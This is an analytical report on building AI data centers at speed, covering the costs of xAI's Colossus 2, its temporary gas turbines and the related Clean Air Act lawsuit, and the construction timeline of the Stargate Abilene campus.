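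The Gun Range data center stands on a former training ground for police and firefighters, and Spam is named after the tinned meat once stored there. Musk expected Gun Range to start by the end of November 2026 and Spam in December. On 1 December Skidmore still described two data centers as in development, so Gun Range had probably not started on time.

xAI also seems to have saved time by not waiting for some approvals. In October 2026, ServerNews reports, Mississippi's environmental regulator alleged that construction on three sites had begun before the state's stormwater permit covered them. It sought up to $25,000 for each day of violation, about $6.1 million in all. At the maximum rate that comes to 244 days across the three sites. The sum is less than a fiftieth of a percent of what Epoch AI estimates the data center has cost, so a fine of this size gives a builder in a hurry little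 reason to wait.

Knuhtsen and colleagues report that Musk is trying to buy hundreds of nearby homes to settle noise complaints and to house construction crews.

### What the site cost

Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Colossus 2 at $9.1 billion in October 2025, $18.6 billion in April 2026 and $35.8 billion in June, and projects $58 billion for a site of 1,531 MW. Each figure is about $38 million per megawatt of IT power. Epoch evidently multiplied the site's IT power by a standard cost per megawatt, so the estimates can't show whether xAI built more cheaply than others.

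SpaceX reports what it actually spent, but only for its AI business as a whole. Capital expenditure there was $12.7 billion in 2025 and $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The first-quarter spending averaged about $86 million a day and made up three quarters of all SpaceX's capital spending in that quarter. The fifteen-month total of $20.5 billion is close to Epoch AI's figure of $18.6 billion for Colossus 2 in early April, although SpaceX's total must also cover the chips that xAI added at Colossus 1 in 2025.

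The June estimate is harder to reconcile with this spending. It implies $17.2 billion of new equipment in ten weeks, more than twice what the AI business spent in the first quarter. SpaceX may have spent much faster in the second quarter. It may also have leased some of the equipment, and leased equipment needn't appear as capital expenditure right away.

An earlier draft of the prospectus gave a much lower figure for the first two clusters. According to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*, SpaceX put their cost at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark, and later removed the number. For 430 MW, that comes to about $1.2 billion, a sixteenth of Epoch AI's estimate for the same clusters, so it almost certainly excludes the chips. The published prospectus is consistent with this, as it refers only to "data center construction costs". Morningstar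 nevertheless treats the figure as SpaceX's full investment and calculates that rent from Anthropic could repay it in under a month. Using Epoch AI's estimate and the same rent of $1.25 billion a month, repayment would take about fifteen months, not counting running costs.

If the deleted figure is roughly right, the building, cooling and other construction made up only a small part of the total cost. An owner replacing a lost site could then pay a large premium for faster construction without adding much to the total, but would still have to find and pay for the chips.

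*Colossus 2 набирает мощность* (2026), another Russian report, reports that in September 2026 the company claimed to have invested more than $90 billion in the region since 2024. That is far more than any figure in the accounts up to March, and more than Epoch AI's projection for the finished site. It may include money the company has committed but not yet spent.

### What the company announced and what outsiders found

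Early expectations for Colossus 2 were too optimistic. In September 2025, Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reported that 200 MW was "up and running" and that a gigawatt was possible three months later. Its source, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, had counted chillers with about 200 MW of cooling capacity and written that the chips had not yet been installed. The site reached a gigawatt about six months later than Bisnow suggested.

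Musk announced in January 2026 that Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt. According to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, a satellite image published by Epoch AI showed only about 350 MW of cooling. Musk's claim was based on 550,000 chips, the same number he gave for the site in his post eight months later.

| Date | Company figure | Outside estimate |
|---|---|---|
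| January 2026 | 1 GW at Colossus 2 | 239 MW of IT power |
| 1 June 2026 | About 1.0 GW of "compute power" at both Memphis sites | 830 MW of IT power at both sites |
| 30 June 2026 | 1.4 GW of "nameplate compute draw" in the whole AI business | 1,286 MW of IT power at both sites |
| 25 September 2026 | 550,000 chips at Colossus 2 | 440,000 chips |
| 30 November 2026 | 770,000 to 990,000 chips, on Musk's September schedule | About 584,000 chips |

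The gap was much narrower by mid-2026, and differences in definition account for some of what remained. Heffernan explains that "nameplate compute draw" is the number of installed chips multiplied by the power each can use, so it can include chips that have no electricity yet. SpaceX's figure of 1.0 gigawatts on 1 June is harder to explain. The two clusters it described as online at Colossus 2 total 430 MW, and Colossus 1 has roughly 300 MW, so either part of the next phase was already running or SpaceX rounded up substantially.

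The chip counts in the right-hand column are converted from H100e at the ratio that Epoch AI's record implies for the first cluster. The last count is for the step from 946 to 1,246 MW, which has no date or published evidence to support it. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, still listed the site at 946 MW. Its general listing gave 946 MW on 27 November and 1,246 MW on 30 November. Epoch AI may have taken some time to notice the new capacity, so xAI could have added it at any point after the middle of June.

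The timing does coincide with a new source of power. On Sunday 29 November, Musk announced that SpaceX was connecting Colossus 2 to TVA's grid at 500 kilovolts (Faisal, 2026, *SpaceX's Colossus 2 Is Plugging Into the TVA Grid*). He said the line would supply almost a gigawatt more. If finished halls already held chips that lacked electricity, the connection could have brought a large block of them into use within days. But Skidmore notes that TVA confirmed only that the site was connected, not how much power was available immediately.

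## Temporary gas turbines in place of a grid connection

Colossus 2 got its high-voltage grid connection at the end of November 2026, about thirteen months after its first cluster probably began to run. Until then xAI relied mainly on gas turbines mounted on trailers, as it had when it opened Colossus 1. The turbines meant xAI did not have to wait for the grid connection, the slowest part of the project, but it has been in court over them since April 2026.

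### Why the grid takes longer than the building

Before a utility connects a customer that wants several hundred megawatts, its engineers have to model how the new load would affect power lines and voltages across the region, including what would happen if it suddenly switched off. If a line or transformer would overload, the utility has to replace it before the customer can draw full power. New lines need permits and agreements with landowners, and a new substation can't operate until its large transformers arrive. Many of these steps depend on the one before, and other customers are waiting for the same engineers and factories.

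A data center is easier to speed up than a grid connection because its owner controls the site and can pay for more crews, so the building can be ready years before grid power is.

### Bringing in a power station on trailers

A gas turbine works like a jet engine attached to a generator. It compresses air, burns gas in it, and uses the hot exhaust to turn a shaft. Manufacturers can assemble smaller models in a factory and ship them on trailers, so much of the work of building a power station is done before the machines reach the site. One of these smaller models, the SMT-130, which xAI uses in both Tennessee and Mississippi, is still almost 100 feet (30 metres) long and weighs more than 200,000 pounds (about 90 tonnes). These figures come from the NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), part of the civil rights organisation's lawsuit against xAI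 over the turbines.

xAI got its turbines quickly by renting them. Its main supplier in 2025 was Solaris Energy Infrastructure, a listed company with a rental fleet of 600 MW. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that September that about 400 MW of the fleet was serving xAI. The two companies had also formed a joint venture, with Solaris holding 50.1% and xAI 49.9%, which was to own about 900 MW of turbines. It spent $112 million in the second quarter of 2025.

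For Colossus 2, xAI put the turbines on the site of a former Duke Energy power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile from the data center. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues saw this as a way to avoid the opposition xAI had met in Tennessee. The old plant may also have had a gas pipeline nearby, which would have saved more time.

To install the turbines, crews laid concrete slabs, put in seventeen transformers, and ran gas, water and electrical lines to each turbine, according to the NAACP. The water goes into the flame to cool it, which reduces nitrogen oxides, the gases that contribute most to smog. Crews had begun work by 1 August 2025, and 18 turbines were on site by the end of the month. The turbines looked connected in Epoch AI's image of 19 October, 79 days after 1 August. Some may have run earlier, since Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues described seven as operating in mid-September.

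Selective catalytic reduction controls nitrogen oxides more thoroughly. The operator injects ammonia into the exhaust, and a catalyst helps it turn the oxides into nitrogen and water. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) says that engineers often design these systems to remove more than 90% of the oxides. However, the operator has to buy and install them in addition to the turbines. In spring 2026, according to the NAACP, only the 14 smallest of 33 turbines at Southaven had suitable controls.

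### Batteries between the turbines and the chips

The chips in a cluster pause together to exchange results, which causes the rapid power swings that xAI had to smooth at Colossus 1. These swings are especially hard for a small power plant to handle. At Southaven, a few dozen turbines would have to absorb each swing alone, whereas hundreds of generators would share it on a regional grid. When demand jumps, the turbines slow slightly before their controls can add fuel, and the frequency of the current drops. If it drops too far, safety equipment disconnects the generators and the cluster loses power.

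Batteries can respond much faster because they have no heavy shaft to speed up. If a cluster's demand swings between 150 and 250 MW and averages 200 MW, the turbines can run at a steady 200 MW while the batteries absorb 50 MW during the dips and supply 50 MW during the peaks. This requires high power but little storage, because 50 MW for one second is only about 14 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an American home uses in half a day. Batteries with more storage can also cover the minutes it takes to start a spare turbine after another fails.

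xAI used Tesla Megapacks again at Colossus 2. Crews connected them before the turbines, so the batteries don't seem to have delayed the first cluster. xAI had added more of them by January 2026.

### From 18 turbines to 69

At Colossus 1, turbines had to supply about 145 MW to run the first cluster at full load. xAI kept adding turbines, and by June 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit law firm that now represents the NAACP, put their number at up to 35 (The Independent, *NAACP files intent to sue Elon Musk's xAI company*). xAI had applied for a permit for 15, and it later kept those and removed 20 (IBTimes UK, *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*). Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the rented capacity at Colossus 1 at about 240 MW in September 2025, which would be 16 MW per permitted turbine.

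The Southaven plant grew much larger. The counts below come from the NAACP's brief for the period up to April 2026, from Rozier's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (2026) for May and July, and from Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk’s Company, xAI* for June. Earthjustice is the NAACP's other law firm in the case.

| Date | Temporary turbines at Southaven |
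|---|---|
| End of August 2025 | 18 |
| December 2025 | 27 |
| 14 April 2026 | 33 |
| May 2026 | 46 |
| June 2026 | 59 |
| July 2026 | 69 |

The 27 turbines had a combined capacity of at least 495 MW, or about 18 MW each. If the later ones were of similar size, the 69 turbines came to about 1,265 MW, close to the 1,324 MW of facility power that Epoch AI's figures imply for Colossus 2 in June. xAI had therefore assembled more than a gigawatt of generation in less than a year. It more than doubled the number of turbines between mid-April and July, while the data center's IT power nearly doubled.

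On 30 July 2026, xAI agreed with the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) to start retiring the turbines on 18 August. It had removed 11 by the end of August (Hardiman, 2026, *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven*). Most of the others must stop by April 2027, and the last by 14 July 2027.

### Whether the turbines needed a permit

The Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution, requires a company to get a permit before it builds a new stationary source of pollution. If the plant could emit more than 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant, the permit must require the best available control technology. The company must use modelling to show that its emissions won't raise local pollution above federal standards. States and some counties issue the permits.

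In Memphis, xAI started its turbines in 2024 without applying for a permit, relying on an exemption that allowed 364 days of operation. The Southern Environmental Law Center argued that this violated the Clean Air Act. The Shelby County Health Department issued a permit for 15 of the turbines on 2 July 2025, according to *Primary documents*, a page on an anonymous wiki that quotes the permit. That was 345 days after Musk announced the start of training, so xAI had used nearly all of the exemption. The NAACP's brief confirms that the county required the best available controls.

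In Mississippi, xAI told MDEQ about its plans on 25 July 2025. Four days later, the agency replied in a two-paragraph letter that the turbines were exempt because they were "mobile", since each would stay on a trailer, and "temporary", since each would leave within twelve months. Mississippi's air rules exempt mobile sources but don't define the term, which gave the agency some room for interpretation.

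The NAACP argues that the turbines aren't mobile sources under federal rules, which define a mobile source as a motor vehicle, a nonroad vehicle or a nonroad engine. It says they aren't vehicles because they don't propel themselves or carry anything. It says they aren't nonroad engines either, because that category excludes engines covered by federal performance standards for stationary equipment, and those standards cover turbines of this size. The NAACP also says the Clean Air Act doesn't exempt a major source of pollution for being temporary, and Mississippi's own rules provide for permits for plants that stay at a site temporarily.

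The EPA strengthened the NAACP's case on 15 January 2026, when it published revised standards for stationary turbines. The agency explained that a turbine on a vehicle still counts as stationary if it doesn't move while operating, and that it hadn't historically treated portable turbines as nonroad engines. The EPA was setting standards for turbines in general and wasn't ruling on xAI's plant, so The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* overstates the agency's position when it reports that the EPA found xAI in violation of federal law.

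MDEQ did not change its interpretation, and xAI kept adding turbines without notifying the agency first. In May 2026, MDEQ told Mississippi Today that xAI didn't have to notify it. The July agreement let 13 turbines stay beyond twelve months, three of them for up to five extra months, because the permanent turbines were late. This weakened one of the two conditions on which MDEQ had based the exemption.

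### The lawsuits as of late 2026

The NAACP sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech on 14 April 2026 in federal court in Mississippi. It asked the court to stop the turbines, order better pollution controls and impose a penalty for each day of violation. In May it requested a preliminary injunction, which would shut the turbines down while the case continued.

In June the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. It argued that the suit threatened the power supply for AI that supports military operations (Bloomberg Government, *Trump DOJ Says xAI Gas Turbines Needed for National Security*, 2026). It also said that Mississippi was responsible for permits and had decided none was necessary. The head of the EPA backed the request in July (Kanu and Wittenberg, *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI*, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted in *DOJ Motion Raises Questions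 About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* that the EPA's January rule appeared to contradict the government's position.

Judge Debra Brown let the Justice Department join on 19 October but refused to dismiss the suit. On 30 October she also rejected xAI's motion to dismiss. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* quotes her conclusion that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's plan. The ruling rejects xAI's main defence but doesn't yet hold the company liable.

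MDEQ responded that it wasn't a party to the case and that the order didn't bind it, according to Mississippi Today's *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges*. Brown had not yet decided on the injunction when she issued her October ruling. *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (Setty, 2026) reported on 30 November that the government was asking for permission to appeal her refusal to dismiss the suit.

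In the spring, an injunction would have cut off most of the power to Colossus 2. It would have less effect now if the new grid line can supply as much as Musk says. xAI already has an air permit for the permanent 41-turbine, 1.2-gigawatt plant it is building at Southaven. *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the state's permit board upheld the permit after a hearing on 9 and 10 November.

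### Noise and air pollution

People who live near the Southaven plant complain of a constant hum and worry about the air they breathe. The nearest homes are half a mile away and an elementary school is about a mile away, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. Stephanie Norvell, an NAACP member who lives within a mile, and her husband have survived cancer and have heart conditions. She fears that gardening or walking outside will worsen their health. Hundreds of people came to a hearing in February 2026 to oppose the permanent plant. No resident spoke in favour at the March meeting where the board approved it, according to Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*.

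xAI has promised sound walls, silencers, quieter turbines and new emission controls for the mobile units, and says it regularly changes how it runs the plant to reduce noise. Southaven's mayor, who supports the project, said in November 2025 that xAI had assured him it would fix any problem within days. But reporters could still hear the hum near homes the following February, according to Mississippi Today's *Public gives resounding no to proposed xAI Southaven permit*.

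The company says its data show that local air still meets or exceeds EPA standards, according to Begeek's *SpaceXAI promet enfin de retirer ses turbines litigieuses d’ici 2027*. The NAACP points out that both nearby counties received an "F" for ozone from the American Lung Association in 2026. That grade reflects pollution from all sources, so it doesn't measure how much the turbines added.

The table shows how running the turbines without full controls could affect emissions. It combines the capacities above with figures from the Memphis permit, the NAACP's engineer and xAI's modelling for the permanent plant. The emissions figures are the most the turbines could emit in a year, and actual emissions may be lower.

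| Turbines | Capacity | Possible nitrogen oxides per year | Per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memphis, 15 with permit | About 240 MW | 87 tons | 0.4 tons |
| Southaven, 27 temporary | 495 MW | 1,733 tons | 3.5 tons |
| Southaven, 41 permanent | 1,200 MW | 425 tons | 0.4 tons |

For the same capacity, the temporary turbines could emit about ten times as much pollution as the permitted ones. In its brief, the NAACP ranks the 27 turbines first for nitrogen oxides among industrial sites around Memphis. The next largest source emitted 743 tons in a year. xAI could have avoided much of this pollution by installing the controls that its Memphis permit required, though that would have taken more equipment and probably more time.

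Nitrogen oxides and fine particles raise the risk of heart and lung disease, so the residents' worries are reasonable even though none of these figures measures harm to a particular person. An MDEQ official said the permanent turbines would not expose nearby residents to unhealthy levels of pollution, according to Particle News' *Mississippi regulators approve xAI’s 41-turbine gas plant for Southaven data hubs*. xAI's own model showed that those turbines would raise pollution above the "significant impact levels" used in permit reviews as far as 20 kilometres away. These levels are a threshold for closer study, so exceeding them doesn't mean that the air is unsafe.

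### What the turbines save and cost

At Colossus 1, the turbines saved at least 185 days compared with waiting for the second substation. Colossus 2 started operating about thirteen months before its high-voltage connection, or ten to eleven months before if the first cluster started only in January 2026. Without turbines, xAI might have pushed harder for an earlier connection, so they may have saved less time than that at Colossus 2. An owner facing the average four-year wait for a grid connection could save several years by using turbines.

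Much of the legal trouble came from the exemption, which saved less time than the use of turbines did. MZX Tech applied for the permanent plant's permit on 22 August 2025 and received it 201 days later, on 11 March 2026. If xAI had waited until then to install its first turbines, and the work had still taken 79 days, the cluster would have had power in late May 2026, about seven months later than it did.

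Better planning could have saved most of those seven months. If xAI had applied for a permit on the day it began to clear land for Colossus 2, the same 201 days for the permit and 79 for the hookup would have had the turbines ready on day 280, 47 days after the first cluster actually started. This assumes that the owner has a site for the turbines from the start, that suitable turbines are available, and that regulators elsewhere act as quickly as Mississippi's, though they are often slower.

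Fuel is a small part of the cost. xAI's permit application says the permanent plant could emit more than 6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. Natural gas releases about 117 pounds of carbon dioxide per million British thermal units (BTU), so that implies:

6 million tons × 2,000 pounds / 117 = about 103 million million-BTU of gas a year.

At an assumed price of $4 per million BTU, the gas would cost about $410 million a year, which is a third of Anthropic's monthly rent to SpaceX. Getting the gas to the site may be harder than paying for it, because the plant would burn about 270 million cubic feet a day at full output and would need a large pipeline nearby with spare capacity.

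The turbines themselves cost more. The Decoder reports that SpaceX plans to spend $2.8 billion on gas turbines over three years, including $2 billion on mobile ones. The $2.8 billion is about 8% of Epoch AI's estimate of Colossus 2's cost up to June 2026. xAI is also paying for two power plants at Southaven, a temporary one and a permanent one to replace it. The mobile turbines may still be a bargain, since $2 billion is less than two months of Anthropic's rent.

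### Whether a second buyer could do the same

A second buyer would have struggled to rent a gigawatt of turbines when xAI was assembling its fleet. In September 2025 xAI accounted for 1,140 MW of Solaris's 1,700 MW order book, or 67%. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues found only about 425 MW still open to new contracts, and they expected xAI to take it. With 1.4 MW of turbines for each megawatt of IT power, 425 MW would run about 300 MW of servers, enough for one cluster slightly larger than the first at Colossus 2. Solaris was also renting some turbines from other companies to meet demand.

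xAI must have found suppliers besides Solaris. Solaris expected to have a little over 1.1 gigawatts running for xAI by the second quarter of 2027, but xAI probably had more than that at Southaven alone by July 2026. According to Begeek's *SpaceX repousse la fin des turbines controversées jusqu’en 2027*, Musk acquired APR Energy, a company that provides temporary gas power, earlier in 2026. If that is right, other customers may no longer be able to rent from its fleet.

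New turbines are also scarce. SpaceX blamed supply chain problems for the delay to its 41 permanent turbines, for which it had a permit and plenty of money. The Vanguard USA cites an Oak Ridge report that puts the wait for some large gas turbines at more than five years. SpaceX has begun making turbine blades itself to speed up production, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. Other builders also want gas power, including those at Stargate Abilene and Meta's Prometheus campus in New Albany, Ohio.

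A well-funded second buyer could therefore probably find enough turbines for a first cluster of 200 to 300 MW within months, but would need several suppliers and more time to reach a gigawatt. Turbines may become easier to get as the 69 at Southaven leave, most of them by April 2027. Whoever controls those turbines could have them running at another site within a few months if that site has gas and a permit, but SpaceX may want many of them for its own next data center.

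## Stargate Abilene: a greenfield campus in twenty-nine months

xAI started both of its Memphis sites with a building that was already standing. At Stargate Abilene, crews put up eight new buildings on Texas scrubland, so the site is a better guide to how long a gigawatt campus takes from bare ground. Epoch AI estimates that the last two buildings began running twenty-nine months after the first land clearing, but Oracle's most recent statement suggests it took slightly longer.

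### Who builds, who owns and who uses

Several companies share the work. Lancium found the land and builds the power infrastructure, according to Parsers VC's *Texas AI Factory "Stargate" Secures Massive Funding Boost*. Crusoe, which began by running Bitcoin mines on surplus natural gas, builds the data center. Oracle leases the buildings, owns the chips and operates them as part of its cloud service. OpenAI, Oracle's customer, uses the chips to train and run its models. The campus is the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion programme of AI data centers led by OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank.

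Oracle pays nothing for a large facility until the builder has delivered it fit for use, and only then buys the equipment to go inside, according to Converge Digest's *Oracle delivers big AI numbers but with escalating capex and guidance pressure*. This protects Oracle from owning expensive chips with nowhere to put them, but it also means that a late hall delays the chips and that Oracle has less reason to have racks ready before a hall is finished.

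### From land clearing to 824 MW

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the growth of the campus as follows:

| Date | Days since construction start | Buildings running | IT power | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 26 September 2025 | 483 | 1 | 103 MW | 127,000 H100e |
| 24 December 2025 | 572 | 2 | 206 MW | 255,000 H100e |
| 23 May 2026 | 722 | 4 | 412 MW | 509,000 H100e |
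| 10 September 2026 | 832 | 6 | 618 MW | 764,000 H100e |
| 1 November 2026 (estimate) | 884 | 8 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100e |

The September 2026 figure has the best support. Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, told analysts on 10 September that Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings to its customer, totaling 618 MW, or 75% of the total capacity. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* quotes him. Epoch AI takes "delivered" to mean the chips were installed and ready, which is reasonable because Oracle supplies the chips.

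Magouyrk gave no date for the last two buildings, so Epoch AI estimated one from satellite images. On 24 March 2026, Building 8 looked roughly as far along as Building 3 had in September 2025. Epoch AI assumed Building 3 had taken seven more months to start running, and added seven months to the March date. But Epoch AI now records Building 3 as starting on 23 May, almost eight months after the September image. Using that interval instead moves the estimate for Building 8 to about 18 November.

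The later date fits better because Oracle described the campus as "nearly complete" on 20 November, according to CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*. Part of the site was therefore probably still unfinished then, and the 824 MW remains unconfirmed.

When the campus reaches a gigawatt depends on the same two buildings. Epoch AI estimates that each building has 147 MW of facility power, so six have 882 MW and seven have 1,029 MW. The campus reaches a gigawatt when its seventh building starts operating, which could have happened any time after 10 September 2026 and may not have happened by 20 November.

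OpenAI used the campus before it was finished. Oracle says that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra at Abilene, and OpenAI had released the model by the September call, when a quarter of the capacity was still to come.

### Eight copies of one building

The buildings are nearly identical. The first two each have about 490,000 square feet (46,000 square metres) of floor space, and Lockwood lists up to 50,000 GPUs per building. Repeating a design lets engineers draw it once, suppliers make long runs of the same parts, and crews repeat familiar work from one building to the next.

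A satellite image from 26 September 2025 shows that work on the buildings overlapped. Building 1 was finished, with rows of parked cars beside it. Trucks and construction equipment still surrounded Building 2, Building 3 had some of its chillers, and Building 4 had a complete roof but was further behind. By mid-November, crews had raised the last piece of the eighth building's frame, according to w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas* (2025).

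The first building took about sixteen months from land clearing to full operation. Crusoe had started on six more buildings by March 2025, before the first had received any chips (Raffetto 2025, *Crusoe Begins Second Phase of Abilene Data Center, Adding Six Buildings*). Building all eight one after another, at sixteen months each, would have taken more than ten years.

There is less evidence that crews got faster at each building with practice. Epoch AI estimates that Buildings 3 and 4 also took about sixteen months from clearing, but it chose their date partly based on how long the first building took. Buildings 5 and 6 were ready almost eighteen months after the second phase began, but crews may not have started on them right away.

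Overlap made capacity arrive faster as the project went on. The campus added an average of 0.2 MW of IT power a day up to September 2025, 1.3 MW a day from then until May 2026, and 1.9 MW a day from May to September. The last rate is close to the 2.0 MW a day that Colossus 2 averaged over its first 472 days. Most of the difference between the two sites comes from the early months. After about sixteen months, Colossus 2 had an estimated 946 MW and Abilene had 103 MW.

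### Why finished buildings stood idle

Buildings at Abilene looked complete from above long before they ran any chips. The first shell was finished in December 2024, according to Cleanview. Oracle began delivering racks in June 2025, and the building was fully operational in late September, about nine months after the shell was finished. Building 4 had its roof by 26 September 2025 and took at least another 239 days to become operational. Epoch AI's default allowance of 150 days from roof to operation would have been much too short for both buildings.

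The lag led Epoch AI to count Buildings 3 and 4 as operational too early. All the power and cooling equipment for Building 3 seemed to be in place by 15 January 2026, and both buildings looked complete on 24 March. On 17 April, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted four buildings as operational. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was running, which is the capacity of only two buildings. Epoch AI then moved its start date for Buildings 3 and 4 to 23 May, noting that fewer cars had been parked beside them in March than beside the first two.

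Even 23 May was probably too early. Oracle said in *From the Q4 earnings call*, published after its 10 June results, that it had delivered 42% of the campus's capacity, or about 3.4 buildings.

The full campus holds about 400,000 GPUs, so 42% is about 168,000. Oracle said it delivered 131,000 between June and August 2026, 1.9 times as many as in the previous three months. That means it delivered about 69,000 between March and May, and the other 99,000 of the 168,000 before March.

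| By | GPUs delivered | Buildings' worth |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | More than 96,000 | 1.9 |
| End of February 2026 | About 99,000 | 2.0 |
| Early June 2026 | About 168,000 | 3.4 |
| End of August 2026 | About 299,000 | 6.0 |

The figures come from three separate Oracle statements and agree closely. But *Oracle denies delays in OpenAI data center construction* reports nearly 200,000 GPUs at Abilene in late 2025, about twice what the two working buildings could hold.

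Oracle delivered almost no chips between December and the end of February, although Building 3 looked nearly ready. Installing the racks can't account for much of that wait. At 72 GPUs per rack, the summer's deliveries come to about 1,820 racks, or 20 a day, within the range of 17 to 26 a day at xAI's sites. A crew working at that pace could fill a building in five weeks.

The rest of the time must have been spent on work that satellites can't see, or on waiting. After the chillers are in place outside, crews still have to finish the fit-out and commissioning indoors. At Building 1, interior work was due to continue until September 2025, three months after the first racks arrived, so Crusoe seems to have handed over some halls while crews finished others. At Buildings 3 and 4, a shortage of chips or electricity could also have delayed work. None of the companies has explained the gap.

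### Two substations and a gas plant

Developers first planned the Abilene site for cryptocurrency mining, and it had a 200 MW substation from 2022, two years before crews cleared land for the data center. Strictly speaking, only the later buildings were a greenfield build. The substation was expanded in 2024, and Epoch AI considers it large enough for the first two buildings. Those buildings would need 294 MW at full load, so either the expansion added at least 94 MW or the buildings drew less than their maximum.

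The other six buildings needed a second substation, with a capacity of one gigawatt. It was unfinished in September 2025 and nearly complete in January 2026. By 28 July it looked complete.

Crusoe also built a 360 MW gas power plant on the site. It ordered ten turbines from GE Vernova and began clearing land for them in December 2024, then applied for an air permit in January 2025. Five turbines were in place that September. Cleanview dates the plant's completion to January 2026, thirteen months after the order. xAI's rented turbines at Southaven appeared connected within 79 days, but Crusoe could take longer because its first building already had grid power.

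Oracle has described the plant as a backup to the grid, according to WTOP News' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion after OpenAI backs away* (2026). But the same article quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying during a 2025 visit to Abilene, "We're burning gas to run this data center." The plant may have run regularly at first and become a backup as more grid power arrived.

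The gas plant and the first substation, at its original size, could together supply 560 MW, nearly enough for four buildings at full load. Six buildings need 882 MW, so by this rough estimate the second substation was probably carrying a large share of the load by September 2026. Buildings 3 and 4 could have run mostly on gas from January, so a lack of generating capacity doesn't easily explain their delay until late spring, unless Oracle wanted to keep the turbines in reserve.

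### The construction workforce

More than 5,000 people worked at Abilene, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay *Thoughts on the AI buildout*. In November 2025 Crusoe thanked 7,000 electricians, construction professionals and other tradespeople, a number that may include everyone who had worked there by then. For the planned 1.2 gigawatts of facility power, these figures come to between four and six workers per megawatt.

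Labour on this scale is a small part of the campus's cost. Employing 5,000 people for the full twenty-nine months, at an assumed $150,000 a year each, would cost about $1.8 billion, or 6% of the $31.2 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the campus. An owner in a hurry could double everyone's pay to attract crews or run extra shifts, and the total would rise by only about 6%.

Finding workers may be harder than paying them. The United States has about 8 million construction workers and 800,000 electricians, so one more campus would need less than 0.1% of the construction workforce. But few of those workers live near any given site or have fitted out a data center, and other campuses need the same specialists. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, building 100 gigawatts with Abilene's number of workers per gigawatt would take 417,000 workers, though builders will probably become more efficient.

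AllMind's *Oracle Delays Some Data Center Projects for OpenAI to 2028* summarises a report, based on unnamed sources, that shortages of labour and materials had delayed some of Oracle's later sites for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028. The report described Abilene as on track. Oracle denied any delay to the sites it needs to meet its contract.

### Announced dates and actual dates

In March 2025, Crusoe planned to energize the first two buildings by mid-2025 and complete the other six by mid-2026. If "complete" means running chips, both dates slipped.

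Crusoe (2025) announced on 30 September 2025 that the first phase was "up and running", but only the first of its two buildings looked finished in a satellite image taken four days earlier. Epoch AI dates full operation of the second building to 24 December, the completion date listed in a state filing for that building's four data halls. The first phase was therefore about three months late measured to the announced start, and about six months late measured to full operation. Crusoe may still have met its original target in a narrow sense, since a building can have electricity before it has many chips.

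Accounts of how quickly the first chips started running also understate the construction time. Converge Digest's *Crusoe energizes Abilene data center online with Oracle and NVIDIA GB200 racks* says the first two buildings came online within "just over a year" of June 2024, but the announcement came almost sixteen months after construction started. *Oracle OAI Data Center Fact Sheet* (2025), an Oracle document published by the office of Rep. Arrington, the local congressman, says OpenAI's work went live less than a year after groundbreaking. Racks began to arrive only in June 2025, so this is true only if groundbreaking is dated later than the first land clearing. w.media, for instance, dates the start of construction to July 2024.

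The target of completing the full campus by mid-2026 stood until shortly before the deadline. On 9 March 2026, Oracle said that two buildings were operational and the rest were progressing as planned, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026). Later that month, WTOP News gave the end of 2026 as the completion date for the remaining six buildings, and in April Epoch AI projected completion in the third quarter. At the end of July, Buildings 5 to 8 had roofs, but crews were still fitting out the interiors. Oracle called the campus "nearly complete" on 20 November, almost five months after the end of June.

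The only disruption the sources explain was caused by winter weather, which damaged or disabled liquid-cooling equipment and took several buildings offline for a few days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*. Only two buildings were in normal operation at the time, so "several" may include some that engineers were still testing. An outage of a few days can't explain a delay of months unless repairs took much longer, and Oracle hasn't said that they did. Much of the other coverage that month was about a separate expansion, beyond the eight buildings, that OpenAI had dropped and Microsoft later took over.

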